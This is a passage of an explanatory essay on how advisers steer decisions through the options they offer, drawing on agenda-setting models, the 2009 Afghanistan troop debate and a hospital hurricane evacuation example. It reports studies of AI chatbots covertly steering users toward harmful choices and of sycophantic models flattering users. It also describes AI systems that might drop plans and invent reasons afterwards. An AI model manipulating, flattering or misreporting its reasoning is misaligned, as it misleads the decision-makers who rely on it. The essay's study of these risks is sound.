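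The same reasoning works with a single decision-maker. Suppose the hospital director would ideally move 50% of the patients, and dislikes a plan more the further it is from 50%. If she decides nothing, nobody moves. Her adviser wants to move 90% and offers her only that plan. She accepts it because 90% is 40 points from her ideal, while moving nobody is 50 points from it.

When the default is below her ideal, the most she would accept is:

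largest acceptable plan = 2 × her ideal − the default

With a default of 0%, she would accept anything up to 100%, so the adviser gets 90%. If the hospital had a standing order to move the sickest 20% whenever a hurricane approached, the adviser could get at most 80%, assuming she says yes when two plans are equally good. With a default of 40%, the limit would be 60%.

A bad default therefore strengthens whoever makes the proposal. Romer and Rosenthal conclude that voters may be better off if a board can raise some tax without their approval, because the board can then no longer threaten them with having no service at all. They suggested testing the model in Oregon, where a school district's fallback budget depended on what it had spent in 1916. If the model is right, districts that spent little in 1916 should have ended up with larger budgets, other things being equal.

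A longer list from the same adviser doesn't help the director. If he offers 90%, 95% and 100%, she still picks 90%. But if a second adviser offers a plan to move 30%, she picks that, because it is only 20 points from her ideal of 50%. The first adviser would then have to offer less than 70% to win her back, and further rounds would bring both offers closer to 50%. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition between real proposers would go that far.

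The director could ask for 50% herself, since modifying a plan is one of her six possible responses. The model applies when she can't, perhaps because she has no time to work out another plan or because the adviser has told her that nothing in between is feasible. It also assumes that the adviser knows exactly what she would accept. A human adviser has to guess this, but an AI adviser that has read all her messages might guess well.

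An adviser can steer a decision through the options it offers without acting in bad faith. Romer and Rosenthal's example of a proposer is a school superintendent who may sincerely believe the town needs more schooling than it wants to pay for.

Groups can be easier to steer than individuals. Suppose three departments have 33 nursing shifts each, and their heads vote on proposals from a chair who wants the shifts for a clinic across town.

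| | Department A | Department B | Department C | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33 | 33 | 33 | 0 |
| After the first vote | 34 | 34 | 0 | 31 |
| After the second vote | 35 | 0 | 1 | 63 |
| After the third vote | 0 | 1 | 2 | 96 |

Two of the three heads gain a shift or more at every vote, yet together they lose nearly everything. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that seeing this coming does not prevent it. In the paper's model, a proposer who can make one proposal after another gets her favourite outcome whatever the default, in a broad class of problems that includes dividing up resources. When the director decides alone, she has some protection, and more than the hospital's board has, because each step has to be an improvement by her own standards.

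### Decoys and middle options

So far the director has known what she wants, and the list has only limited what she could get. Experiments on consumers suggest that a list can also change what people want.

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) asked students to choose between products such as cars and restaurants, then added a *decoy*, an option clearly worse than one of the originals but not the other. Adding the decoy raised the share choosing the product it resembled by about nine percentage points on average, even though an option that hardly anyone should want ought to make no difference.

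The decoy effect has been hard to reproduce when options are not described with numbers. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) could reproduce it when they described products by numerical ratings, but mostly not when people saw pictures or tried the products. Yang and Lynn (2014) found a reliable effect in only 11 of 91 attempts. Huber and his colleagues replied that decoys work only if people notice that one option is worse and don't already have a strong preference.

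People are similarly drawn to middle options. Simonson and Tversky (1992) offered people a cheap camera and a better one, and their choices split evenly. When the options also included a much more expensive camera, 57% chose the middle one and only 22% the cheapest. Some of this may be sensible, since shoppers can learn something about what is normal from the range of products on sale, but a director can't learn this from a range that an adviser has invented.

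An extra option can also make people more likely to stay with the default. Redelmeier and Shafir (1995) found that family doctors were less likely to prescribe a new drug for a patient with arthritis when they had two suitable drugs than when they had one.

Evacuation plans are mostly described in words, so a decoy may have little effect on a director who reads them carefully. It could have more effect on her decision matrix, a table of numbers, where it can change the result even if it doesn't sway her judgment. When storm safety counted double, her three plans tied at 8. If somebody adds the throwaway plan to evacuate everyone to the more distant inland hospital, which in this case is also slightly more exposed to the storm, the ranks of the others change.

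| | Evacuate everyone | Evacuate to the second hospital | Move the sickest | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety in the storm (counted double) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Safety in transit | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Cost | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | 8 | 12 | 10 | 10 |

Evacuating everyone now wins outright, although nothing about the storm, the building or her priorities has changed. The staff can prevent this by removing dominated plans before ranking the rest.

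### Did the president have four options or one?

Officials have long suspected advisers of deliberately making their preferred option the middle one. The National Interest's *"Option C" and Other Gimmicks* (2013) quotes a history of the Vietnam War by Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts, who describe policy papers that set the preferred course between "two patently unacceptable extremes of humiliating defeat and total war". The middle course usually meant a gradual increase in troops. Each increase looked reasonable, but after several the commitment was enormous.

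President Barack Obama suspected something similar in 2009. That March he had approved a review by Bruce Riedel, a former CIA analyst, which recommended a fully resourced counterinsurgency in Afghanistan. This meant building up the Afghan government as well as fighting the Taliban. General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander, then worked out how many troops the strategy would require. In October, ABC News' *The President's 3 Options on Afghanistan Troops* described three choices: no more troops, 40,000 more, or far more than 40,000. McChrystal recommended the middle one.

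On 11 November, Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, presented four options. Woodward, in *Obama's Wars*, reconstructs the meeting:

- 85,000 more troops;
- 40,000;
- 30,000 to 35,000, with a decision a year later on whether to send the last brigade;
- 20,000, for a narrower "hybrid" mission.

Obama considered the first and last unrealistic. He pointed out that the other two were nearly the same, because the third was the second without its final brigade. "You have essentially given me one option," said Obama, who had asked for three real ones about ten days earlier. Mullen answered that the military had tried to present a range but believed McChrystal's option was the best. Mullen later said he "didn't see any other path".

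Vice President Joe Biden had worked on the hybrid with General James Cartwright, Mullen's deputy, outside the normal chain of command. Logan's *Obligatory Bob Woodward Post* quotes an account in which Mullen did not want to take it to the president and told Cartwright, "We're not providing that."

Mullen and Robert Gates, then defence secretary, later gave historians at the University of Virginia their account, in transcripts released in March 2026 (Miller Center, *About the Barack Obama Oral History Project*). In the Miller Center's *Mike Mullen Oral History, interview 1*, Mullen argues that the mission Obama had approved could be carried out in only two or three ways, and that the president had to change the mission if he wanted fewer troops. McChrystal's first figure had been 80,000, and the military had halved it by leaving less dangerous parts of the country uncovered. Mullen dismissed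 the hybrid partly because McChrystal, whom he considered the world's leading expert on counterterrorism, said it wouldn't work.

Gates makes much the same case in the Miller Center's *Robert Gates Oral History, interview 2*. He thinks the White House never grasped how ambitious a mission it had approved in March, or that a large request for troops would follow. He had been urging a narrower aim, an Afghan government that could hold off the Taliban and keep al-Qaeda out.

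Both sides have a point, because they were using "option" in different senses. Mullen offered courses of action for one mission, which differed mainly in the number of troops. Obama wanted to compare different missions, including one that got American forces out sooner. A chart at the meeting showed 108,000 troops at the peak and 68,000 six years later, the same number that were already there. The staff could have met Obama's request only by reopening the decision he had made in March, which required his permission. *Mending the Broken Dialogue*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. The military needs guidance before it can develop options, but a president can't give good guidance without knowing what each option would involve.

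That explains why the options were similar, but it doesn't excuse Mullen's reluctance to show the president the hybrid option. He was free to present McChrystal's objections along with it, and it ended up among the four options anyway.

The pressure on Obama also came from outside the meeting. McChrystal's bleak assessment had leaked to the press, and he, General David Petraeus and Mullen had all publicly called for more troops. In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, this made the default worse, since a president who sent nobody would be rejecting his generals' published advice in a war they said he might soon lose. Gates says he repeatedly told Obama that this was not an orchestrated campaign, but doubts that he ever convinced him. Mullen also denies any intent, but accepts that the effect was the same: "we boxed him in". Payne (2023) finds that, in general, officers sometimes press a president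 on purpose, for instance by exaggerating the cost of a plan they dislike, but can also do it by accident, because a recommendation presented as the "best military advice" may sound like an ultimatum.

Three days after the meeting, the Joint Chiefs produced a revised chart with a faster withdrawal. The faster withdrawal depended on four "key assumptions", including that the Taliban's sanctuaries in Pakistan would be eliminated or severely degraded. According to Woodward, nothing in the strategy review had suggested that any of the four was likely. But the chart stated them, which made it easier to see how unreliable the promised withdrawal was.

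Obama eventually helped to design an option that combined the 30,000 troops Gates had recommended with a date for starting to leave. Military Strategy Magazine quotes his announcement on 1 December that the troops would begin to come home after 18 months. Adding an option meant he didn't have to choose from the list he was given, but it took most of the autumn and a great deal of his attention, so a hospital director with 20 hours could not do the same.

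Suspicion can also make the next set of options worse. A former White House official quoted by The National Interest explains that if planners need 50,000 troops and expect the president to halve every request, they will ask for 100,000. The president then has good reason to halve the request, and neither side learns what the other really thinks.

### Steering by AI

An AI adviser can steer people in the same ways, and it can also argue with them. Sabour and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-Making Is Susceptible to AI-Driven Manipulation*, had 233 people discuss financial and emotional problems with a chatbot. Some used a neutral chatbot designed to help, and others used one with hidden instructions to push an option that was worse for them. On the financial problems, about 60% of people with a manipulative chatbot moved towards the harmful option, compared with 36% with a neutral one.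 Chatbots given a set of psychological tactics were about as effective as those simply instructed to steer people.

In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher and colleagues (2025) gave American Democrats and Republicans a task closer to the director's. Each participant played a mayor dividing a budget among four public services, and could consult a language model that leaned left, right or neither way. Participants shifted their budgets in the direction the model leaned, even when it leaned against their own party.

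In both experiments the model could persuade people by talking to them, so the results don't show how much it could influence them just by leaving options out. Older research on search engines is more relevant to that question. Epstein and Robertson (2015) changed only the order of search results about election candidates, and shifted the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. Few participants noticed. Voters who know little about the candidates may be unusually easy to influence, but a director facing her first hurricane could be in a similar position.

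The order of options can also bias the AI itself. Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, had models shop on a mock website and found that a product's position on the page strongly affected whether they bought it. The favoured positions differed between models. A system that narrows 300 evacuation plans to three might therefore pick some of them because of their position in the file. This would keep other plans from the director just as deliberate steering would, even though nobody intended it.

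She still needs to know which kind of steering she is dealing with, because the remedies differ. Shuffling the plans and running the system again would expose an accidental preference for whichever plan is listed first. But if the system's supplier had told it to favour a particular ambulance company, that company would come first however often she shuffled. To guard against that, she needs to know who wrote the system's instructions and to get options from somebody with no stake in the contract.

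### Options written to please

An adviser can also steer a decision towards what the decision-maker already wants. Suppose the director mentions early on that she would like to move about half the patients, and the staff brings her plans for moving 45%, 50% and 55%. She will be pleased with all of them, but if the forecast calls for moving 90%, she may not find out in time.

Military procedure makes this easy, because commanders give guidance on the first day and often review the tentative plans. Staffs need that guidance, but ambitious officers can also use it to work out which answer the commander wants. Mullen accused his deputy, Cartwright, of roughly this, saying that he gave the White House staff the smaller force they wanted. An option from outside the hierarchy may therefore be independent of the staff but still shaped by what the boss wants.

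In language models the same habit is called *sycophancy*, and training encourages it when it rewards users' approval. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model days after releasing it because the updated model flattered users. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, such as whether people clicked a thumbs-up.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who received sycophantic advice about a personal conflict became more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the sycophantic answers as better and trusted them more. Developers have since replaced those models, and personal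 conflicts differ from decisions such as whether to evacuate. Still, the participants' preference for sycophantic answers is a reason not to judge an AI adviser by how satisfied commanders are with it.

The director can protect herself with little effort by giving the system the facts, the mission and her limits without revealing which plan she favours. Her staff could also submit the same request twice in separate conversations, once saying that she is inclined to stay and once that she is inclined to leave. If the list of plans or the estimated dangers change, the system is responding to her stated preference. A change in the recommendation alone is harder to interpret, because her preference may reflect how she weighs the risks.

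### Which remedies work?

The hospital example gives a rough test of the usual remedies. The director still wants 50%, the adviser still wants 90%, and the default is 0% unless stated otherwise.

| Change to the procedure | Result |
|---|---|
| None (the adviser offers 90%, 95% and 100%) | 90% |
| The director sets her criteria first | 90% |
| She can answer "none of these", and nobody moves | 90% |
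| A standing order moves 20% by default | 80% |
| A second adviser adds 30% | 30% |
| A record shows that the staff discarded a workable plan for 60% | 60% |

Setting criteria first doesn't stop an adviser from steering the decision by leaving plans out, because it adds no plan to the list. It still guards against weights chosen to suit a favourite, and it would show the decision-maker that even the best plan on the list falls far short of what she asked for. But if the adviser proposes the criteria as well as the plans, he can use both to steer her decision.

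A "none of these" option doesn't help by itself, because the director already had the right to refuse, and refusing left her with something worse. It helps only if a refusal produces a new list before the default takes effect. She could ask for the first list by hour 6, which would leave 14 hours to reject it and get another. The same adviser could still come back with 88%, so somebody else should write the second list.

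Independent options help most in this example, provided they reach the director. The staff should be able to attach objections to the second adviser's plan but not to remove it, as Mullen tried to do with the hybrid. Two advisers who both want 90% are no better than one. Models from different companies often share errors, so a second AI may add little. The head of nursing, who fears deaths on the road, is more likely to propose 30%.

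*Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) proposes that when commanders can't follow an AI's reasoning, several independently developed systems should work on the same problem. If the systems agreed, their answer would go to the commander, and if they disagreed, a person would investigate. The idea comes from artillery, where crews fire only after separate calculations of the aim match. The paper reports no trial of it, and agreement is a weaker test for plans than for aiming a gun, which has one correct answer. Two sound evacuation plans can differ because they weigh the same dangers differently. An evacuation director would therefore learn more by seeing the differing plans, even when most of the systems agreed on one.

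The easiest remedy is a record of discarded options, with one line for each plan giving who or what ruled it out and which test it failed. The director can check a reason such as "Not feasible: needs 30 ambulances, we have 20", which becomes out of date if ten more ambulances arrive. Plans rejected for reasons such as "Not acceptable: two patients may die on the road" belong at the top of the record, because she should make that judgment herself. An AI system that discards 297 plans should group them by reason, because nobody will read 297 lines.

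The record is limited to plans that somebody thought of. A system can also drop a plan and invent a respectable reason afterwards. Her staff can test for that by changing the fact behind the stated reason, for instance by telling the system that 30 ambulances are now available, and checking whether it offers the plan for 60% again.

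## How should an AI adviser's brief be laid out, and how could it be tested?

The record of discarded options would fill only a line or two of the page the director reads. The rest of the page depends partly on whether the adviser should recommend a plan at all, and the people who write rules for military and commercial AI disagree about that.

### Options without a recommendation

French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, want armed forces to use AI only as an *option generator*. The system would quickly produce several courses of action within legal, ethical and practical limits, with the pros and cons of each if there was time. A person would then choose. Developers would have to program the system never to present just one option, because French and Lindsay think a lone option "becomes the voice of authority".

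Their main worry is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what an automated system reports without checking it. They cite a 1999 flight-simulator experiment in which people with an automated aid noticed 59% of the problems that the aid failed to announce, compared with 97% for people without the aid. In a small 1992 study in a NASA simulator, a computerised checklist suggested shutting down one engine when the instruments showed worse damage to the other. Three-quarters of the crews using it shut down the suggested engine, compared with a quarter of the crews using a paper checklist.

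Both results are good reasons to be wary of automated advice. But both studies compared having an aid with having none, so they don't show that people are more careful with three suggestions than with one.

All the options in a list can also rest on the same mistake. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. In French and Lindsay's account, the ship's radar system misidentified the plane as a fighter and nobody in a command crew of 18 disagreed, although the plane was broadcasting civilian signals. The US Navy's investigation put more of the blame on the crew than on the equipment. A list of three ways to deal with a fighter would not have helped the crew, because they needed to see that the identification was an assumption and that the civilian signals contradicted it.

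NATO researchers take a broader view in a report on "meaningful human control" of military AI, published on 14 January (GovConExec, *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, 2026). They list 17 possible methods, from design guidelines to metrics, and treat control as something that depends on people and technology together at every stage of a system's life (summarised by Nordic Defence Sector). On that view, a well-designed page won't give the director control if her staff have never practised with it, or if it reaches her an hour before the deadline. *Operational Art In The Digital Age* (Hochfellner, 2026) proposes that officers learn to use AI in planning exercises with compulsory pauses for reflection, to counter automation bias.

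### What a score leaves out

COA-GPT, an experimental US Army system, uses a language model to write courses of action and then tests them in a simulation. A plan earns 10 points for each enemy unit destroyed or piece of key terrain taken, and loses 10 for each friendly unit lost or forced to retreat. The software also counts casualties on both sides.

In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, compares this scoring with the body counts of the Vietnam War, which only 2% of American commanders considered an effective measure of success. Gallitelli objects that the scores ignore morale, civilians and long-term consequences. The simulation also assumes that everyone knows where every unit is.

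The hospital could make the same mistake. Suppose its software gave 10 points for each patient delivered safely inland and subtracted 10 for each death. A full evacuation in which two patients died would score 1,960 and staying with no deaths would score zero, so the software would recommend evacuating even in good weather.

Gallitelli still wants armies to use such systems, partly because they can produce dozens of plans when a staff has time for two or three. He wants a later version to give each plan confidence estimates and risk intervals, and he wants commanders to be able to trace a recommendation back to its assumptions. He is right about the scores, but the problem isn't unique to AI, because the hospital's decision matrix can also hide what matters.

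A probability range is most useful next to a tipping point. If the engineer puts the chance of a flood between 10% and 30%, the director's 15% tipping point falls inside the range, so a better estimate could change her decision. If the range is 20% to 30%, all of it is above the tipping point, and she can decide without a better estimate.

COA-GPT also gives each unit one order at the start of the simulation and cannot revise it. It lost more friendly forces than methods that kept updating their orders. A brief for the hospital therefore needs to include times when somebody will report back.

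### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI does not forbid its models to make recommendations. On 29 October 2026 it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants them to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment when their instructions do not cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that a model may take a side when asked, but should otherwise approach questions objectively and not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

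A model should be truthful about what it knows and what it is unsure of, and should strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that applies this to advice. The model can point out consequences the user has overlooked and help the user reflect, but must not treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made.

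So if the director typed "Should we stay or go?", a model following the Spec could answer "Go", which French and Lindsay would not allow. Most of OpenAI's rules are defaults that users and developers can change, so the hospital can ask for options instead. It should check that the model provides them, because OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

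On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code meant to guide the development of its own models from 2027, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts in an interview for Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, as THE Journal reported that month. By the same principle, if the hospital requires a named checker for every assumption and the system can't find one, it should leave the space blank instead of inventing a name.

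### A one-page brief for the hospital

Suppose the adviser produces the following page at hour 6. The director has already scored the harm from each outcome. A flood scores 100 if everyone stays, and a full evacuation scores 15. Moving the 40 sickest patients scores 10 if the generators stay dry and 60 if they flood.

**Decision:** Where should the 200 patients be when the hurricane arrives at hour 60? The decision is due by hour 20, or by hour 12 if the road will close early.

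**Option A:** Evacuate everyone inland, which takes 36 hours. Safest in a flood, but the most journeys.

**Option B:** Move the 40 sickest and shelter the rest here. Fewer journeys, but it splits the nurses.

**Option C:** Keep everyone here. No journeys, but everything depends on the generators.

| Assumption | Options | Who checks, by when | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coast road stays open until hour 56 | A | Transport manager, hour 10 | A closure at hour 48 strands 44 patients |
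| All 20 ambulances stay with the hospital | A | Transport manager, hour 10 | Losing half at hour 30 strands 61 patients |
| The generators stay dry | B, C | Head of maintenance, hour 18 | The building loses power with the roads shut |
| Two more days of fuel arrive | B, C | Head of maintenance, hour 18 | The generators stop after two days |
| Thirty nurses report each night | B, C | Head of nursing, hour 12 | Some wards have no nurse |

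**Tipping point:** A is better than C if the chance of a flood in the generator room is above 15%. B is never the best option. The estimated chance of a flood is 20%, with a range of 10% to 30%. Confidence in this estimate is low because the only survey is 20 years old.

**Risks:** Under A or B, two frail patients may die on the road. A flood could cut the power with 160 patients inside under B, or 200 under C. The warning sign to watch for is a surge forecast above three metres.

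**Strongest objection:** Head of nursing: A could kill frail patients to avoid a flood that probably won't happen.

**Discarded:** Using the upper floors depends on a hired generator, which the supplier cannot promise to deliver before hour 50. The second inland hospital is no safer than the first and is twice as far away.

**Recommendation:** A, unless maintenance puts the chance of flooding below 15%. Reserve all 20 ambulances now.

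### What each part costs

The page has about 300 words. At 240 words a minute, a typical speed for silent reading, the director needs about 75 seconds to read it. A recommendation with a short rationale might take her 12 seconds.

The decision and its deadline come first because her options expire. That part takes seven seconds to read, and the three options take about ten. A fourth option would add only a few seconds of reading, but she would have six pairs to compare instead of three.

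The assumptions take 24 seconds, nearly a third of the total, but they are worth including because the director can hand each one to somebody else to check while she does other work. Writing down the times also exposes a problem that is easy to miss in a paragraph of reasons. An evacuation that starts at hour 20 needs the road until hour 56. If the road closes 12 hours before the storm, everyone has to be out by hour 48, so the director would have to order the evacuation by hour 12, six hours before maintenance reports on the generators.

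She could ask maintenance to report sooner. She could also start moving the 40 sickest patients at hour 12, which would keep the ambulances busy for about seven hours, and decide about the others when the report arrives at hour 18, but some frail patients might then be moved unnecessarily.

The tipping point takes 11 seconds and is useful only if the scores behind it are her own. It also shows why the brief doesn't recommend moving the sickest. At a 15% chance of flooding, that plan has an expected score of 17.5, where lower is better, against 15 for each of the other two. At any other chance of flooding, at least one of them still scores better. The brief lists the plan as a fallback in case the ambulance company withdraws half its fleet.

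The risks take eight seconds to read. If the page had to be shorter, they would be the first thing to cut, because the assumptions already cover the flood and the objection covers the deaths on the road. The objection takes only four seconds. It names the person who made it, who in this case believes it, so that the director can talk to them. The discarded plans take six or seven seconds, and the first would become an option again if another supplier could deliver a generator in time.

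The recommendation takes four seconds to read. Putting it last gives the director a chance to form her own view first, but a tired reader will skip to the bottom of the page. The staff could instead print it on the back and leave a space on the front for her to write down which way she is leaning. This is a small version of Hochfellner's pause for reflection and takes perhaps half a minute.

Checking the five assumptions takes more work than reading them, though. It requires several telephone calls and a visit to the generator room, which three people have to fit in while preparing for a hurricane.

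### When one recommendation is enough

The director should ask for a single recommendation when these conditions hold:

- there is little time to compare plans;
- somebody can score the answer as right or wrong;
- the adviser has a better record than she or her staff have on similar questions;
- the people she answers to agree on the goal.

If the last three hold, she can use a single recommendation even when she has plenty of time. When time is short, she can accept a thin record but not a disagreement about goals, because a fast answer would settle that disagreement without anyone noticing.

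Timing the lifts and ambulances meets all four conditions. Choosing the order in which to clear the wards if water enters the building at hour 55 might also meet them, if the staff have tested the system on drills. Deciding whether to evacuate at all fails at least two, because no adviser has a long record of hospital evacuations and the head of nursing and the board may want different things. When a decision like that must be made within minutes, the best substitute is a plan people agreed on in advance.

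Gallitelli makes a similar distinction. In missile defence, where seconds matter, he would let AI act within preset limits while a person watches and can veto it. In complex urban fighting, where the system is more likely to misidentify people, he wants a person to control every critical decision.

An adviser's track record has to be longer than most people would guess before it is good evidence of reliability. An adviser that is right 75% of the time has about a 6% chance of getting ten answers in a row right. Thirty in a row is better evidence, because even an adviser that is right 90% of the time has only about a 4% chance of doing that.

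### A trial of four formats

The case for the one-page brief rests on reasoning and on experiments with other tasks, so somebody should test the brief directly. Researchers could have one model analyze a set of planning cases, then present each analysis in four formats without changing its content.

| Format | What participants see |
|---|---|
| Answer | The recommended plan |
| Answer with rationale | The recommended plan and the reasons for it |
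| Options | The one-page brief without its recommendation |
| Full brief | The one-page brief with its recommendation last |

The recommendation would be the same wherever it appears. The last two formats would be identical except for the recommendation, so comparing them would isolate its effect. Each person should see only one format, because someone who has used a list of assumptions may keep looking for assumptions in a format that doesn't list them.

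Everybody would work through 12 cases, which takes an hour at five minutes each. Each case would come with a folder of source documents, such as the ambulance contract and the maintenance survey. In eight cases the advice would be sound. In the other four it would depend on a false assumption that changes which plan is best. For example, the adviser might count on 20 ambulances when the contract provides 14. A good adviser would probably give bad advice less often than this, but with fewer planted errors the trial would need many more people.

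The one-page brief should include two of the four false assumptions and omit the other two. Including all four would favour the formats that list assumptions. People may also treat a list as complete and stop looking, much as the people in the flight simulator missed problems that their aid didn't flag. A format that helped people catch the listed errors but made them more likely to miss the others could do more harm than good.

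The researchers would measure four things:

- **Decision quality.** Where the case sets the goals, this is how much worse the chosen plan is than the best one. Staying at a 20% risk of flooding, for instance, is 5 points worse than evacuating. Where the goals are open, participants would answer a questionnaire about trade-offs a week earlier, and the measure would be whether their choice fits their answers.
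- **Errors caught.** A participant has to name the false assumption or ask somebody to check it. Rejecting the plan for another reason doesn't count. The people marking the answers should not know which format each participant saw.
- **Time taken.** This includes time spent in the folder of documents.
- **What would have changed their minds.** After each decision, the researchers take the page away and ask which fact would have led to a different choice, and at what value. They then change that fact and ask the participant to decide again. Someone who says "a flood risk under 15%" should switch when it falls to 5%.

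The eight sound cases matter as much as the seeded ones, because they would show whether the full brief also leads people to reject more good advice.

### How many people it would take

Suppose 50% of people catch a planted error with an answer and a rationale, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 65% with the full brief. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are those two shares, the standard approximation is:

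people per format = 10.5 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 10.5 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. It also keeps the total risk of a false alarm at about 5% when the researchers compare the full brief with each of the other three formats. The formula gives 10.5 × 0.4775 / 0.0225, or 223 people per format.

Each person meets two errors of each kind, so the trial needs fewer people, but not half as many, because someone who catches one error is more likely to catch the other. If the correlation between the two is 0.3, each person counts as about 1.5 people who meet one error each. The trial then needs 145 people per format, or 580 in all, and about 650 if one in ten drops out. Detecting a rise of 10 points, from 50% to 60%, would take more than twice as many. The starting figure of 50% is a guess, so the researchers should run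 a small pilot first.

Few researchers could recruit 650 hospital managers or staff officers, so they could run the main trial with people who have some training in emergency planning and a smaller one with 80 experienced professionals, 20 per format. By the same formula, the smaller trial could reliably detect only a gap as large as the one in the flight simulator, 59% against 97%. It would still show whether professionals use the page in the same way as the main trial's participants, for instance whether they open the documents.

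The researchers should publish beforehand which results would favour each format. The full brief would be worth the extra minute if people caught more of the listed errors, missed no more of the unlisted ones and made better decisions overall. If an answer with a rationale led to equally good decisions in less time, the director should get that instead.

Four earlier studies have covered parts of this design. Three of them, by Bansal et al., Le et al. and Warren et al., varied the reasons or evidence that came with AI advice, but none of their tasks involved choosing a plan. The groups in Lussier's study had to plan, but without AI advice. None of the four planted a false assumption in an AI-written plan.

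The US Air Force could fill the gap in its next DASH trials by randomly assigning the format of the advice, at little extra cost, and asking each participant afterwards what would have changed the decision.
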